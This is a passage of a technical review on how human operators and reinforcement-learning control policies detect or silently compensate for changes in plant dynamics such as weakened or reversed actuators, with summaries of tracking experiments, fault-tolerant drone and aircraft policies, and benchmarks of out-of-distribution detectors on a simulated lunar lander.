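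To test the model, Miller and Elkind had three young men control a single integrator whose gain could be 10, 2, -2 or -10. The men released a button when they noticed a change. Miller and Elkind set the limit using the cases in which the gain fell, because the error built up slowly enough to measure. The model predicted detections about 0.4 seconds before they occurred, which human reaction and decision time could explain.

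The three participants always identified a gain increase or a reversal correctly, but they mistook almost half of the gain decreases for reversals. The model made the same mistake in most of those runs. The mistake is understandable because a gain decrease can look like a reversal. Suppose a stick movement that used to slow the error's growth by 10 units now slows it by only 2, while the target's motion speeds it up by 3. The error grows faster after the correction than before it, as it would if the controls had reversed. Weir and Phatak also found operators reversing their control when the experimenter had not reversed the sign, and suggested that the operators were guarding against the large error that a real reversal would soon cause.

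Detection times measured by a button press include the time needed to decide and move a finger. Niemela and Krendel avoided this in 1975 by sounding a tone at various moments around a sign reversal. The person had not yet noticed the reversal if the tone lowered the peak error, and had already noticed it if the tone made no difference. Only one person took part in this experiment. Niemela and Krendel concluded that detection required the error and its rate of change to be well outside their normal ranges at the same time, with the error already growing. In a few runs of their main experiment, the error was heading back towards zero when the controls reversed. It never became large, and the operator probably noticed nothing.

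### The supervisory model and the Delft experiments

In 1969 Phatak and Bekey proposed a model in which a supervisor inside the operator watches the error and the error rate and chooses between practised ways of controlling. It works through a fixed sequence:

1. While both quantities stay within a first limit, the operator continues as before.
2. When either crosses that limit, the operator switches to the control law for the next, more difficult plant on a mental list.
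3. The supervisor waits for the error rate to change sign, then checks a second limit. If the error and its rate stay inside, the new control law was the right one. If they don't, the operator moves to the next plant on the list.

Phatak and Bekey set the limits from recordings of a trained pilot controlling a simulated vertical take-off aircraft in which one or both stabilising feedback loops could fail. The model reproduced a double failure fairly well. But the limits came from one kind of aircraft and one pilot, and there was no rule for setting them for another plant without repeating the experiment.

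Van Ham tested the first limit at Delft University of Technology with six students experienced in similar tasks. Each completed 16 simulator runs of 90 seconds, using a compensatory display to keep an aircraft's pitch on target. Between 33 and 45 seconds into each run, the plant went from behaving roughly like a single integrator to a double integrator. Participants were instructed to pull a trigger on the stick when they noticed the change.

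The median delay was 6.6 seconds, but some participants took more than 40 seconds. Three presses came before the change, and one change went unreported. The original limit was twice the largest error rate in normal tracking, and the error or its rate exceeded that limit at only one press. Based on the thesis's table of averages, the limit is about 12 standard deviations of the normal error and 6 of the normal error rate (elsewhere the thesis gives 18 and 9). Van Ham then looked for a better limit.

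| Share of the 96 runs | Before 2.2 seconds | 2.2 to 7.4 seconds | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' presses | 6% | 50% | 43% | 1% |
| Original limit | 0% | 0% | 7% | 93% |
| Limit of 3.9 standard deviations | 9% | 47% | 32% | 11.5% |

Van Ham expected a detection time of 2.2 to 7.4 seconds, based on earlier work by Plaetinck and colleagues. In *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error*, van Ham, Pool and Mulder (2022) conclude from this experiment that statistical outliers in the error and its rate can predict human adaptation effectively. The result is clear evidence against the original limit but weaker evidence for the new limit of 3.9, which van Ham chose because it fitted these 96 runs best. Similar totals also don't show that the model and the person detected the change at the same time in the same run.

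The late presses are more informative. A double integrator controlled as if it were a single one soon becomes unstable, yet the participants who pressed after 40 seconds had kept the aircraft under control. Van Ham fitted a simple control law to three-second stretches of each run and found that participants responded more strongly to the error rate after the change, as a double integrator requires. This response reached its new average after 7.2 seconds in runs with a prompt press and 7.9 seconds in runs with a late one. In many runs, participants changed how they controlled the aircraft well before they pressed. Van Ham interprets this to mean that they adapted unconsciously and noticed later.

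This is probably right for the longest delays, but the experiment can't show whether it holds for the shorter ones. Participants had to steer and report with the same hand, and some may have noticed a difference but waited to report it until they were sure. Van Ham also timed adaptation by the first moment a noisy estimate exceeded its later average, and chance fluctuations could make that moment earlier.

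An alarm that ignores the commands, such as the supervisory model's limit on the error, can also miss a change that makes the plant easier to control. Barragan (2023), in *Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics*, studied changes in both directions with fifteen participants and a pursuit display. When the plant becomes easier to control, an operator who carries on as before makes corrections that are far too strong, but the loop stays stable and the error doesn't grow abnormally large. In simulations of this change, Barragan tried limits on the error, the stick position, the marker position and the rates of all three, and none classified more than 31% of runs correctly.

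The participants could still detect the change. A limit on the marker's acceleration classified 99.4% of the runs correctly, compared with 88.9% for a limit on the error when the plant became harder. Acceleration makes sense as a cue because, once the stick sets speed, a quick stick movement makes the marker jump. Neither limit predicted detection time well. Barragan concludes that the relationship between the operator's inputs and the plant's response matters for detection, so the explanation again involves something like Miller and Elkind's comparison.

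### Controlling and watching

If operators detect a change by comparing their actions with the results, someone who only watches should be at a disadvantage. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested this with five student pilots. In some trials the students tracked a target in two dimensions, and in others they watched an autopilot that made errors of about the same size. Four to six times in each 150-second trial, the plant changed from mostly speed control to mostly acceleration control. The computer made the change only while the error was small, so that no sudden jump would reveal it. It restored the normal plant when the student pressed to report a change, or after six seconds.

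All five people detected changes faster when they were controlling than when they were watching. Wickens and Kessel describe controllers as only slightly less accurate, using a score that also accounts for false alarms. The difference in raw detections looks larger. With no extra task, controllers reported an average of 48% of changes within the six seconds, while watchers reported 69%, with slightly more false alarms.

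Wickens and Kessel's explanation fits both results. After a change, a controller starts to move the stick differently and can feel the difference through proprioception, the sense of one's own movements, which gives them a cue the watcher doesn't have. But this adaptation also reduces the visible error, while watchers saw an autopilot that never adapted and whose error kept growing. Controllers' detections accumulated quickly for the first one to two seconds and then much more slowly, whereas watchers' accumulated at a steadier rate. A person at the controls therefore has a short period when the change is easy to feel before their own successful compensation masks it. Wickens and Kessel also cite McDonnell's anecdotal reports from 1966 of operators who adapted to a change without detecting it.

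The evidence for the role of proprioception is indirect. Stick speed rose before the average detection time, but faster stick movement 0.6 seconds after a change correlated only modestly with earlier presses, and the size of the visible error was a better predictor. No condition removed the feel of the stick while leaving the person in control.

Other comparisons disagree about who detects failures sooner. Young found that people who were watching took two to five times as long to detect a failure as people who were controlling, but his watchers saw another person's display, and that person's adaptation reduced the error they were looking for. Ephrath found the opposite in a simulated landing, where people missed fewer failures and detected them faster on the axis that the autopilot was flying. His failures were gradual deviations from the flight path, and correcting them did not require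 a new way of controlling. Wickens and Kessel argue that the people controlling therefore got little information about the failure through their hands. Ephrath attributed much of the difference to the greater workload of controlling, although a review by MITRE reports that he and Curry later concluded that the type of participation also had a separate effect. Being in control seems to help mainly when the fault changes what a correction does, and much less when it only adds an error.

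### Correcting in a mirror

Young's participants dealt with reversals so quickly partly because they had practised with reversed controls. Mirror-reversal experiments test how people handle a reversal when their usual correction is ingrained. In 2021, Alkis Hadjiosif, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith reported three such experiments, in which a total of 47 people made reaching movements with mirror-reversed visual feedback.

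The researchers found that implicit adaptation, the adjustment people make without intending to, continued under mirror reversal and amplified the errors. Suppose the target is straight ahead and the hand goes 5 degrees too far to the right. The mirrored cursor appears 5 degrees to the left, so the habitual correction moves the next reach further right. If each reach corrects a tenth of the visible error, the hand is 5.5 degrees off on the next reach and about 13 degrees off after ten corrections.

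They compared two explanations of this adaptation. In one, the brain updates a prediction of what each movement will do and plans the next movement from it. This process could learn the reversal, because the mirror makes the old predictions wrong. In the other, each error directly adjusts the next movement in the direction that was right before the mirror. The results fitted the second explanation. That process resembles an adaptive controller designed for a known sign of b, since the correction keeps getting stronger without any check on whether it helped.

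The participants may still have been aware of the mirror. A person can recognise a reversal and deliberately aim the other way while the automatic process keeps pushing in the wrong direction. The experiments measured adaptation, not how long people took to recognise the reversal. They therefore show that people can make corrections without recognising a reversed control, but not how often people fail to recognise one.

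### Why detection may be slower at work

The tracking experiments give good evidence that practised people can detect a sudden change while they are controlling the system, often within seconds, and reasonable evidence that they sometimes adapt before they detect it. The detection delays are harder to apply outside these experiments. Van Ham's participants knew that a change was coming, and it came once in every run, always in the same direction. Wickens and Kessel's participants met a change roughly every half minute. An airline pilot may fly for years without a control failure, and an odd response has many likelier explanations, such as turbulence.

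Some features of the experiments may have lengthened the delays instead. Van Ham's participants found the change hard to recognise, and van Ham thinks that more practice at detecting it would have made their reports more consistent. Of the six participants, three usually detected the change within the expected time and three took much longer, so a different group of six could easily have produced a different median.

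The changes were also abrupt, and operators saw new evidence on the display many times a second, whereas a player in a puzzle game sees one result per move. If an actuator weakened slowly, an operator would have time to adapt without ever feeling a clear difference. A more realistic test would include long periods in which nothing changes and use people who don't expect a fault. Each person could provide only one measurement, because the first unexpected change, or the first question about it, would reveal the experiment's purpose.

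## Learned policies that compensate for faults without reporting them

Van Ham's participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a change, sometimes long after they had adapted to it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may adapt to a weak motor within seconds, but its only output is the next command, so nobody learns of the fault unless engineers add a way to detect it.

### How a policy adapts while its weights stay fixed

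Engineers often train a policy on many simulated plants that vary randomly in properties such as mass, friction or motor strength, a method called domain randomisation. A policy that receives only the current measurements has to learn one way of acting that works tolerably on all of these plants. If it also receives recent history, it can do better, because the history contains evidence about which plant it is controlling.

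In the running example, suppose that b differs from one training run to the next but always lies between 0.5 and 1. A good policy could take the last 50 steps and compute

b̂ = Σ u(t)·(x(t+1) - x(t)) / Σ u(t)²

and then apply u = -0.5x / b̂. This formula never changes, but its result does. If b halves, b̂ moves from about 1 to about 0.5 as the older steps drop out of the window, the gain doubles, and the loop factor returns to 0.5. Reinforcement learning doesn't write down such a formula, but it can produce a network that has much the same effect.

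The approach became well known through OpenAI's robot hand, trained in randomised simulations in 2018 and 2019, and the four-legged robots of Ashish Kumar and colleagues in 2021. Kumar's team added a separate network that estimates conditions such as friction and load from recent states and actions.

*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao et al., 2026) uses a similar design for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. A small network, the encoder, estimates six numbers, with a variance for each, from every recent transition (the drone's measurements, its command, the reward and the next measurements). It then combines the estimates across transitions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. The policy network receives the six combined numbers, the drone's velocity and attitude, and the positions of the next two waypoints.

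Nobody assigns a meaning to the six numbers. During training, the encoder's score depends partly on how well the numbers help predict the drone's next movement and reward, so they end up containing information about whatever varies between the simulated drones. Both networks are frozen in flight, and only the estimate changes.

### A quadrotor with a weakened rotor

Zhou and colleagues trained the policy on 20 faulty drones at once. In each drone, one of the four rotors had lost 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of its thrust. The policy never received the location or size of the fault. They compared this policy on 100 random simulated tracks with two others that had the same policy network and reward but no encoder.

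| Thrust lost by one rotor | Trained on a healthy drone | Trained on faulty drones, no estimate | Trained on faulty drones, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | over 96% | nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | over 96% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 31% | over 70% |

Within the trained range, the estimate shortened the flights but made little difference to the success rate. Its main benefit came at 60%, beyond the trained range, where the policy also began to break down, failing on more than a quarter of the tracks.

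For real flights, the team replaced one propeller with a smaller one that reduced thrust by about 30%, 45% or 70% at a typical hover. They moved the weak propeller to a different rotor for each set of trials. The drone completed both test tracks at every level of loss, but two tracks per level are too few to estimate a success rate. The fault was also present from take-off, so these flights don't show how the drone would handle a propeller that broke in the air.

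A 70% loss is close to the physical limit for this drone. Its full thrust is 3.5 times its weight, so in a level hover each rotor supplies about 29% of its maximum. A rotor that has lost 70% of its thrust can still supply 30%, so a slightly larger loss would saturate it even in a hover.

Between three runs on the same track, the researchers attached magnets to the drone while it hovered, raising its mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 grams. They had trained a separate policy for this test on masses up to 500 grams. The three paths stayed very similar, but the flight time rose from 2.68 to 3.52 seconds. Hovering gave the encoder time to update its estimate. In training, the encoder used a store of up to 256 transitions, and at 100 decisions per second a store of that size takes about 2.6 seconds to refill. Until then, the estimate mixes data from before and after the change.

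The system raises no alarm, but an engineer could build one from several of its signals. The six numbers should move away from their usual values when a rotor weakens. The autopilot should also send uneven motor commands, because it has to drive the weak rotor harder than the other three. Training also produced a network that predicts the drone's movement from the six numbers, and its errors could serve as a residual, although the deployed system runs only the encoder and the policy.

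### Driving on ice without an estimate

A policy can also compensate without any internal estimate. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies that receive the car's forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn and planned path, but no history. Their detailed driving simulator ran at about two steps per second, too slow for training, so they trained networks to imitate its physics and then trained the policies in this copy at about 6,000 steps per second. They tested the policies in the original simulator, on a 2.8-kilometre track with seven patches of ice.

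Over ten runs, the best policy covered an average of 83.4% of the track before the car spun out. A policy trained the same way but without ice covered 40.4%. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the training conditions, and suggest that a policy may not need history if those conditions are varied enough.

Because the policy has no memory, the same measurements always lead to the same command, on ice or on asphalt. The policy can respond to ice only once the car has begun to slide, which changes the sideways speed and the rate of turn. A monitor inside the policy could find no more evidence of ice than the current measurements contain. A monitor outside the policy could do better by storing past steering commands and comparing them with how the car turned, but nothing in the system did this.

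The policy was also unreliable. In 200 turning scenes inside the faster copy, with the road icy from the third second, a policy trained in the same way succeeded 19.5% of the time, compared with 18% for one trained without ice.

### When a policy receives the diagnosis

Gu and colleagues also trained a version that received a correct label for the surface, asphalt or ice, at every step. It covered only 28.8% of the track, compared with 83.4% for the same policy without labels. They argue that the label led the policy to rely on the copy's imperfect version of ice, whereas a policy without labels had to respond to the car's actual motion. The labels made little difference with another type of learned physics (53.5% against 58.7%), so the harm may depend on how the copy was wrong.

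One of the aircraft policies in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* also failed despite receiving accurate fault information. All of the paper's policies receive the position of any stuck aileron or rudder. In training, a surface could jam at its centre or at a quarter or half of its range in either direction. The tests added intermediate positions and flutter, a new kind of fault in which the surface jumped between positions for up to ten seconds. Training and testing both took place in simulation, with 1,000 flights per set of tests.

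One policy was a plain network that received the fault information as six extra inputs. In the others, a second network used that information to adjust the main network's internal workings.

| Policy | Worst error, stuck rudder | Worst error, fluttering rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 36.8 m | 159.9 m |
| Second network rescales signals inside the first | 21.3 m | 26.7 m |
| Second network adjusts the first one's weights | 21.6 m | 29.9 m |

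The plain network therefore had a correct diagnosis throughout and still strayed 160 metres from its path. The weight-adjusting design was not dependable either. One version, which differed only in the size of its adjustment, strayed more than 150 metres under flutter.

Flutter would also make the diagnosis harder to supply in a real aircraft, because each position lasts only 0.2 to 1 second, or 5 to 25 control steps. Position sensors on the surfaces could track these changes, but an estimator based on the aircraft's motion might still output the previous position. The policies have one input that a monitor could use without a diagnosis. It measures how far each command is from its limit, with 1 for ordinary steady flight and 0 for saturation.

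### Corrections added after training

The controller in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* handles faults that were absent from the policy's training. Before deployment, engineers record how a simulated body's joints move when the frozen policy runs without a fault. During operation, the controller receives no information about the fault. It compares the joints' movement with this record at the same point in the stride and learns small corrections, which it adds to the policy's commands.

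The paper compares it with a policy that acts on an estimate of the fault. A network trained on labelled examples estimates the fault's type and severity from recent states and actions. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs with moderate faults.

| Simulated body and fault | Frozen policy | Policy with estimated fault | Frozen policy with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak actuators | 3,612 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
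| HalfCheetah, stiffer joints | 5,093 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, more friction | 11,958 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Ant, weak actuators | 4,542 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant, stiffer joints | 3,816 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Ant, more friction | 3,796 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
| Humanoid, weak actuators | 8,168 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, stiffer joints | 10,108 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, more friction | 11,099 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

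The corrections raised the average score in all nine cases, though individual runs varied widely. The policy given an estimate of the fault beat the frozen policy in only two of the nine, even though it was trained on the same kinds and severities of fault as the test. These scores don't show whether its estimates were wrong, because it was also a separate policy, trained differently. At some of the most severe fault levels, the ant and the humanoid performed worse with the corrections than with the frozen policy alone. The humanoid tests applied weak actuators and stiff joints only to the lower body, because the same faults in every joint made the humanoid collapse almost at once, with or without corrections.

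This controller has something close to an alarm. It keeps a running average of the reward and allows stronger corrections when that average falls far enough below its best value. In one test, the corrections stayed near zero until an actuator fault began, rose while it lasted, and faded after it ended. But the controller also responds when the average hasn't improved for 100 steps, which can happen to a healthy policy that is already doing as well as it can. An engineer who wanted an alarm would have to leave out this second trigger and measure how often the first one gives false alarms.

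The other signal is the average squared size of the corrections over an episode, which measures effort. The paper treats a lasting increase as a sign of a persistent mismatch between the policy and the plant. Its remedy is to build the corrections permanently into the policy or a fixed add-on, so that the adaptive part can return to zero and be ready for the next fault. The effort signal then returns to normal although the actuator is still weak, and the evidence of the fault is lost unless someone has logged the earlier increase.

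The design is also unsuited to reversed actuators. A safeguard blocks any correction that opposes the frozen policy's overall command, so the controller can only assist. If every actuator reversed, the safeguard would block the right correction. The experiments covered weakened and biased actuators but not reversed ones.

### A trained policy on top of an adaptive controller

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial by Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), combines a trained policy with a classical adaptive controller. The policy makes a simulated HalfCheetah run by choosing a target angle for each of its six joints, and a simple controller at each joint turns the target into a motor command. Partway through the test, the researchers halved the damping in all the joints, as lubrication might. The original policy, which commanded the motors directly, then performed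 much worse. Adding joint controllers with fixed gains helped only slightly.

The target angles were still right, because the body could run with the same gait as before. Only the joints' response to commands had changed, so the researchers let the joint controllers adapt. They had fitted a model of each joint's normal response to 200,000 steps of healthy running, and each controller now adjusted its gain on joint speed until the joint behaved like the model again. If a healthy joint has damping d, and the controller adds k times the joint speed to the motor command, the effective damping is d - k. When the damping falls to d/2, a gain of -d/2 restores the effective damping to d. The adaptation worked well enough for the unchanged policy to control the body again.

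This hybrid has signals better suited to an alarm than those of the other systems. It adapts using its one-step prediction error, which is a residual, and the adapted gain has a physical meaning. But the researchers knew that the damping would change and allowed only the matching gain to adapt. They also had to make the adaptation very slow to keep it stable, and they lost the theoretical guarantees of the classical method by using the one-step error. The demonstration covers a single change, and Vernade and colleagues list detecting changes as a question for research on policies that continue to learn.

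Adaptive controllers can track their targets without finding the plant's true parameters, so an adapted gain can be evidence that something has changed without showing what.

### Whether an internal estimate amounts to detection

A policy like Zhou's infers how its plant behaves and acts accordingly, so it has arguably already detected the fault. The estimate does carry useful information. At a 60% thrust loss, the policy with an estimate succeeded more than twice as often as the one without. Kumar's team also found that parts of their robot's estimate shifted when the robot slipped on an oily patch.

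Researchers can test directly what such an estimate contains by training a small classifier to recover the fault from it. OpenAI's team ran a similar test with their robot hand and found that classifiers could predict properties of the simulation, such as whether the cube was larger than average, from the policy's memory. Cube size isn't a fault, however, and Zhou and colleagues report no such test for thrust loss.

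Even with an informative estimate, detecting a fault requires deciding that something has changed. A policy can adjust to every fluctuation in the estimate without deciding which ones are real, but someone has to decide that before ordering a repair. In the running example, b̂ computed from 50 healthy steps has a standard deviation of about 0.25. An error of that size hardly matters for control. If b̂ is 0.75 when b is really 1, the gain becomes 0.67 and the loop still settles quickly. But an alarm that triggers when b̂ falls below 0.5 would go off by chance on about one healthy estimate in 50.

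Zhou's encoder makes the decision harder because it ignores the order of the transitions when it combines them, so its estimate at any moment contains no record of a change. Its stated uncertainty may not reveal a change either. Suppose 128 transitions each give a guess with a variance of 1, and half of the guesses are 0 while the other half are 2. The combined estimate is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.09, the same as if all 128 guesses had been 1. The encoder could learn to give unfamiliar transitions a larger variance, which would help. A monitor would need to store earlier estimates and compare them with later ones.

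Policies without a fault estimate can also perform well after a fault. The randomised quadrotor policy without an encoder still completed over 96% of its tracks with a 45% thrust loss, and the best driving policy had no memory. Good performance after a fault therefore isn't evidence that a policy has detected the fault or represents it internally.

Outside the trained range, the estimate may settle on the nearest familiar case. The policy that estimates the fault's type and severity has this limit built into its training labels. They scale severity from 0 to 1 over the trained range, count anything beyond it as 1, and have no category for an unknown fault. The policy's performance collapsed when the researchers introduced an unfamiliar fault late in a run. Zhou's drones may have had the same problem on the tracks they failed at 60%, but the success rates alone can't confirm it. The successful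 flights don't show that the encoder recognised a larger loss either, because a policy can succeed with a wrong estimate. In the running example, a policy that treats b = 0.4 as b = 0.5 still gets a loop factor of 0.6, which is adequate.

The same mistake is dangerous if the actuator reverses. With b at -1, a policy whose estimate b̂ can go no lower than 0.5 doubles its gain. Deviations then double at every step instead of growing by half, as they would without adaptation. An alarm on b̂ would wrongly indicate that the actuator is at half strength. The prediction error would show that the actuator is not simply weaker, because the policy expects each push of size u to move x by 0.5u, but x moves by u in the opposite direction.

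## Benchmarks of change detectors attached to learned policies

An engineer can also leave the policy unchanged and attach a separate detector. The detector learns normal operation from recorded runs of the healthy system, then gives each new time step a score that rises as the data look less normal. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, because it looks for data unlike the policy's training data. They designed most of these detectors for unusual data in general, and some of the scores can't respond to a change in an action's effect until the damage is visible.

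### What each kind of detector measures

The simplest detectors score how far the current state is from the states of normal operation. Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations and allows for correlations between variables. Kernel density estimation (KDE) estimates how often normal runs visit each region. In the running example, such a detector would receive only x, which feedback keeps close to its usual range after b halves, so the score hardly changes. If the actuator dies, the score rises once x has drifted far enough. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, then scores new data by how badly it reconstructs them. It has the same weakness if it receives only states. All three methods can do better if they score the state, the action and the next state together, because an ordinary push followed by an ordinary state can still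 be an unusual combination.

Other detectors compute features over a window of recent steps, such as the average, spread, slope and autocorrelation (how similar each value is to the previous one). When b halves, the autocorrelation of x rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because deviations take longer to die away. A long enough window can reveal a weaker correction even if the detector doesn't see the controller's commands. But like other data from this loop, the window can't distinguish a weaker actuator from a less stable plant.

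A detector based on prediction error measures the effect of an action most directly. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, then scores how much the actual next state differs from the prediction. This is the residual test with a learned model in place of an engineer's equations.

Ensemble disagreement measures how much the predictions of several networks differ when each is trained on a different sample of the same data. The networks tend to disagree in situations with little training data. The score depends only on the state and action given to the networks, not on the actual result. Suppose x is 4, the controller applies -2 and the actuator is dead. Every network predicts 2, so the disagreement is zero even though x stays at 4. The score can rise only later, if the fault moves the plant into states with little training data.

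Simple measures can do well on standard tests. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only an average over each episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. This detector matched or beat more elaborate ones, improving accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. They infer that many kinds of anomaly show up in simple statistics. Masked faults may be an exception. In the running example, the average of x is zero before and after b halves, so any detection would depend on the similarity measure.

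### One lunar lander and nine anomalies

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on the same task, in which a trained policy lands a simulated spacecraft by firing its left, main or right engine, or none, at each step. The state consists of the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine anomalies. Each anomaly began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

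Five of the anomalies altered the recorded observations after the flight. They added noise, set readings to zero at random (dropout), shuffled readings over time (broken correlations), shifted all the readings and made them more variable (regime switch), or delayed them. The policy never received the corrupted readings, so it couldn't react to them as it would to a bad sensor. These tests therefore measure only how well a detector recognises an altered log.

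The other four anomalies took effect during the flight:

- A stuck actuator repeated an earlier engine action on some or all steps, whatever the policy commanded.
- Scaled dynamics multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant.
- Gradual drift increased that multiplier over 200 steps.
- An action-specific change applied the multiplier only when the policy fired the main engine.

The action-specific change comes closest to a change in control effectiveness, because it alters the result of one command and leaves the others alone.

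Mittag and colleagues calculated the AUROC by comparing each altered flight with a normal flight that had the same random seed, using the same time steps. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learned model's error typically rises late in an episode, for example near contact with the ground, whether or not there is a fault, so comparing steps before and after the change would have been misleading. One of the eight detectors, which measures how fast similar stretches of flight diverge, separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812 on flights with no anomaly. Its average AUROC over the nine anomalies was 0.901 in the before-and-after comparison, but 0.539 when altered and normal flights were compared at the same time steps.

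For each anomaly, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and that detector's average delay before an alarm. Flights without an alarm count as a delay of 334 steps. The last column gives the shortest average delay among the eight detectors.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay, in steps | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
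| Broken correlations | Window features | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Regime switch | KDE | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed observations | Prediction error | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
| Stuck actuator | KDE | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Scaled dynamics | Prediction error | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Gradual drift | Prediction error | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
| Main engine only | Prediction error | 0.636 | 334 (no alarms) | 146 |

The detectors caught corrupted readings almost perfectly, except when the readings were only delayed. A delayed reading looks normal by itself because the lander produced it a few steps earlier. Changes in how the lander responded were harder to detect, and the change tied to one action was the hardest.

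The result of 0.919 for the stuck actuator is less encouraging than it looks. KDE measures how unusual a situation is and doesn't predict what a command should do. It did well because a stuck engine soon takes the lander to places where normal flights don't go. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this as a diagnosis of the actuator. If the policy managed to mask a fault, the lander would not stray in this way, and KDE would have little to detect.

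The scoring may explain part of the low result for the main engine. The benchmark labels every step after the change as abnormal, even when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the main engine fired on 27% of these steps, a detector that recognised every affected step but could only guess on the rest would have an AUROC of only about 0.64. But the prediction-error detector raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights, so even the affected steps did not produce errors beyond the range of normal flight.

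### Good rankings and late alarms

The prediction-error detector had the highest average AUROC of the eight, 0.874, and also the longest average delay, 272 steps. The delay depends on the alarm threshold, but AUROC does not. Mittag and colleagues set this detector's threshold at its highest score on held-out normal data, so one unusually high score in a normal flight could determine it. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of their scores on normal data.

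This detector may also miss small faults because it draws several random predictions from its networks and scores the error of the closest one. If the actual result is half a standard deviation from where it should be, one of the draws will probably still land near it.

With scaled dynamics, the detector based on window features ranked steps almost as well as the prediction-error detector (AUROC 0.899 against 0.927) and raised an alarm after 27 steps on average instead of 297. A lower threshold would have made the prediction-error detector faster, but one low enough to catch 95% of altered steps would also flag 17% of normal steps. At the same 95% catch rate, the best detector for the stuck actuator would flag 51% of normal steps. For the main-engine change, the detector with the highest AUROC would flag 88%, compared with about 95% for random guessing. These figures are for single steps,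 and a monitor that pooled evidence over many steps could do better.

The short delays should be read with some caution, because the benchmark's tables don't give the false-alarm rates at the same thresholds. In the main engine test, the quickest alarms came from a cumulative-sum detector whose AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so those alarms probably had little to do with the engine.

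Mittag and colleagues also varied the size of the change in scaled dynamics and measured how well the prediction-error detector coped.

| Multiplier on the lander's movements | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of altered ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17% |

The 0.927 result applies to a lander whose movements are more than twice their normal size. When they are only 15% larger, the detector is not much better than chance. All the multipliers are above 1, so the benchmark does not test an engine that is weak or pushes the wrong way. The multiplier also scales the effects of gravity and momentum, not just the engine's thrust.

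All of these results come from one environment and one policy, with thresholds that nobody tuned for speed. Mittag and colleagues present them as a worked example of their software. The detectors could easily rank differently on a robot with twenty joints.

### Detecting a change and switching to another policy

Some learning systems use a detected change to decide which policy to run. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced an early system of this kind. The system keeps a library of models, each paired with a policy, and scores each model by how well it predicts what is happening. When no model predicts well enough, the system adds a new one and trains it from scratch on data collected after the change. This resembles multiple-model supervision, except that the system learns its models and can add more.

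*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) reports higher returns with a method that looks for changes in the stream of states, actions and rewards. The method works only with finite sets of states and actions, and it would need modification if the order of the changes were unknown. Extending it to large or continuous problems remained future work.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, extended the idea to continuous control. For each context, meaning a period with fixed dynamics and a fixed goal, an ensemble of networks learns to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. A version of the cumulative-sum test compares the current context with every other known context, and also with the possibility that the context is new.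 In one dimension, the evidence for a new context at each step amounts to

(z² - δ²) / 2

where z is the prediction error in standard deviations and δ sets how large an error has to be to count as evidence of change. The designer doesn't have to guess what the failure will look like, which the ordinary test requires.

Using z² makes the test less sensitive to mild faults, because z² ignores the direction of the error. In the running example, halving b raises the average of z² only from 1 to 1.14. δ must then be above 1 to keep the total from climbing in a healthy loop, but below about 1.07 for the total to climb after the fault. A test that checks whether the errors oppose the push is not limited to such a narrow range of settings.

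Alegre and colleagues tested the method on the simulated HalfCheetah by disabling a joint, reversing the torque at a joint, adding a headwind or changing the target speed. They chose very high thresholds, such as 100, compared with 6.9 in this report's earlier examples. The test statistics still crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change, so at a threshold of 100 they must have risen by tens of units per step. When an earlier context returned, the system usually recognised it and reused the old policy. After training, it also coped with contexts that changed every 25 steps, earning almost as much reward as an ideal system with no detection delay.

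This is good evidence that a learned model that takes the action into account can detect a dead or reversed joint quickly, at least in a simulator. In the headwind, however, the system kept using its model of normal conditions. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind barely changed the dynamics and reduced the reward only slightly. Ignoring the wind was reasonable for control, but an operator who wanted to know about it would have received no alarm. The system also needs a warm-up period in each new context before it can test for the next change, so a second fault soon after the first could go undetected.

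### Detecting a change and relearning

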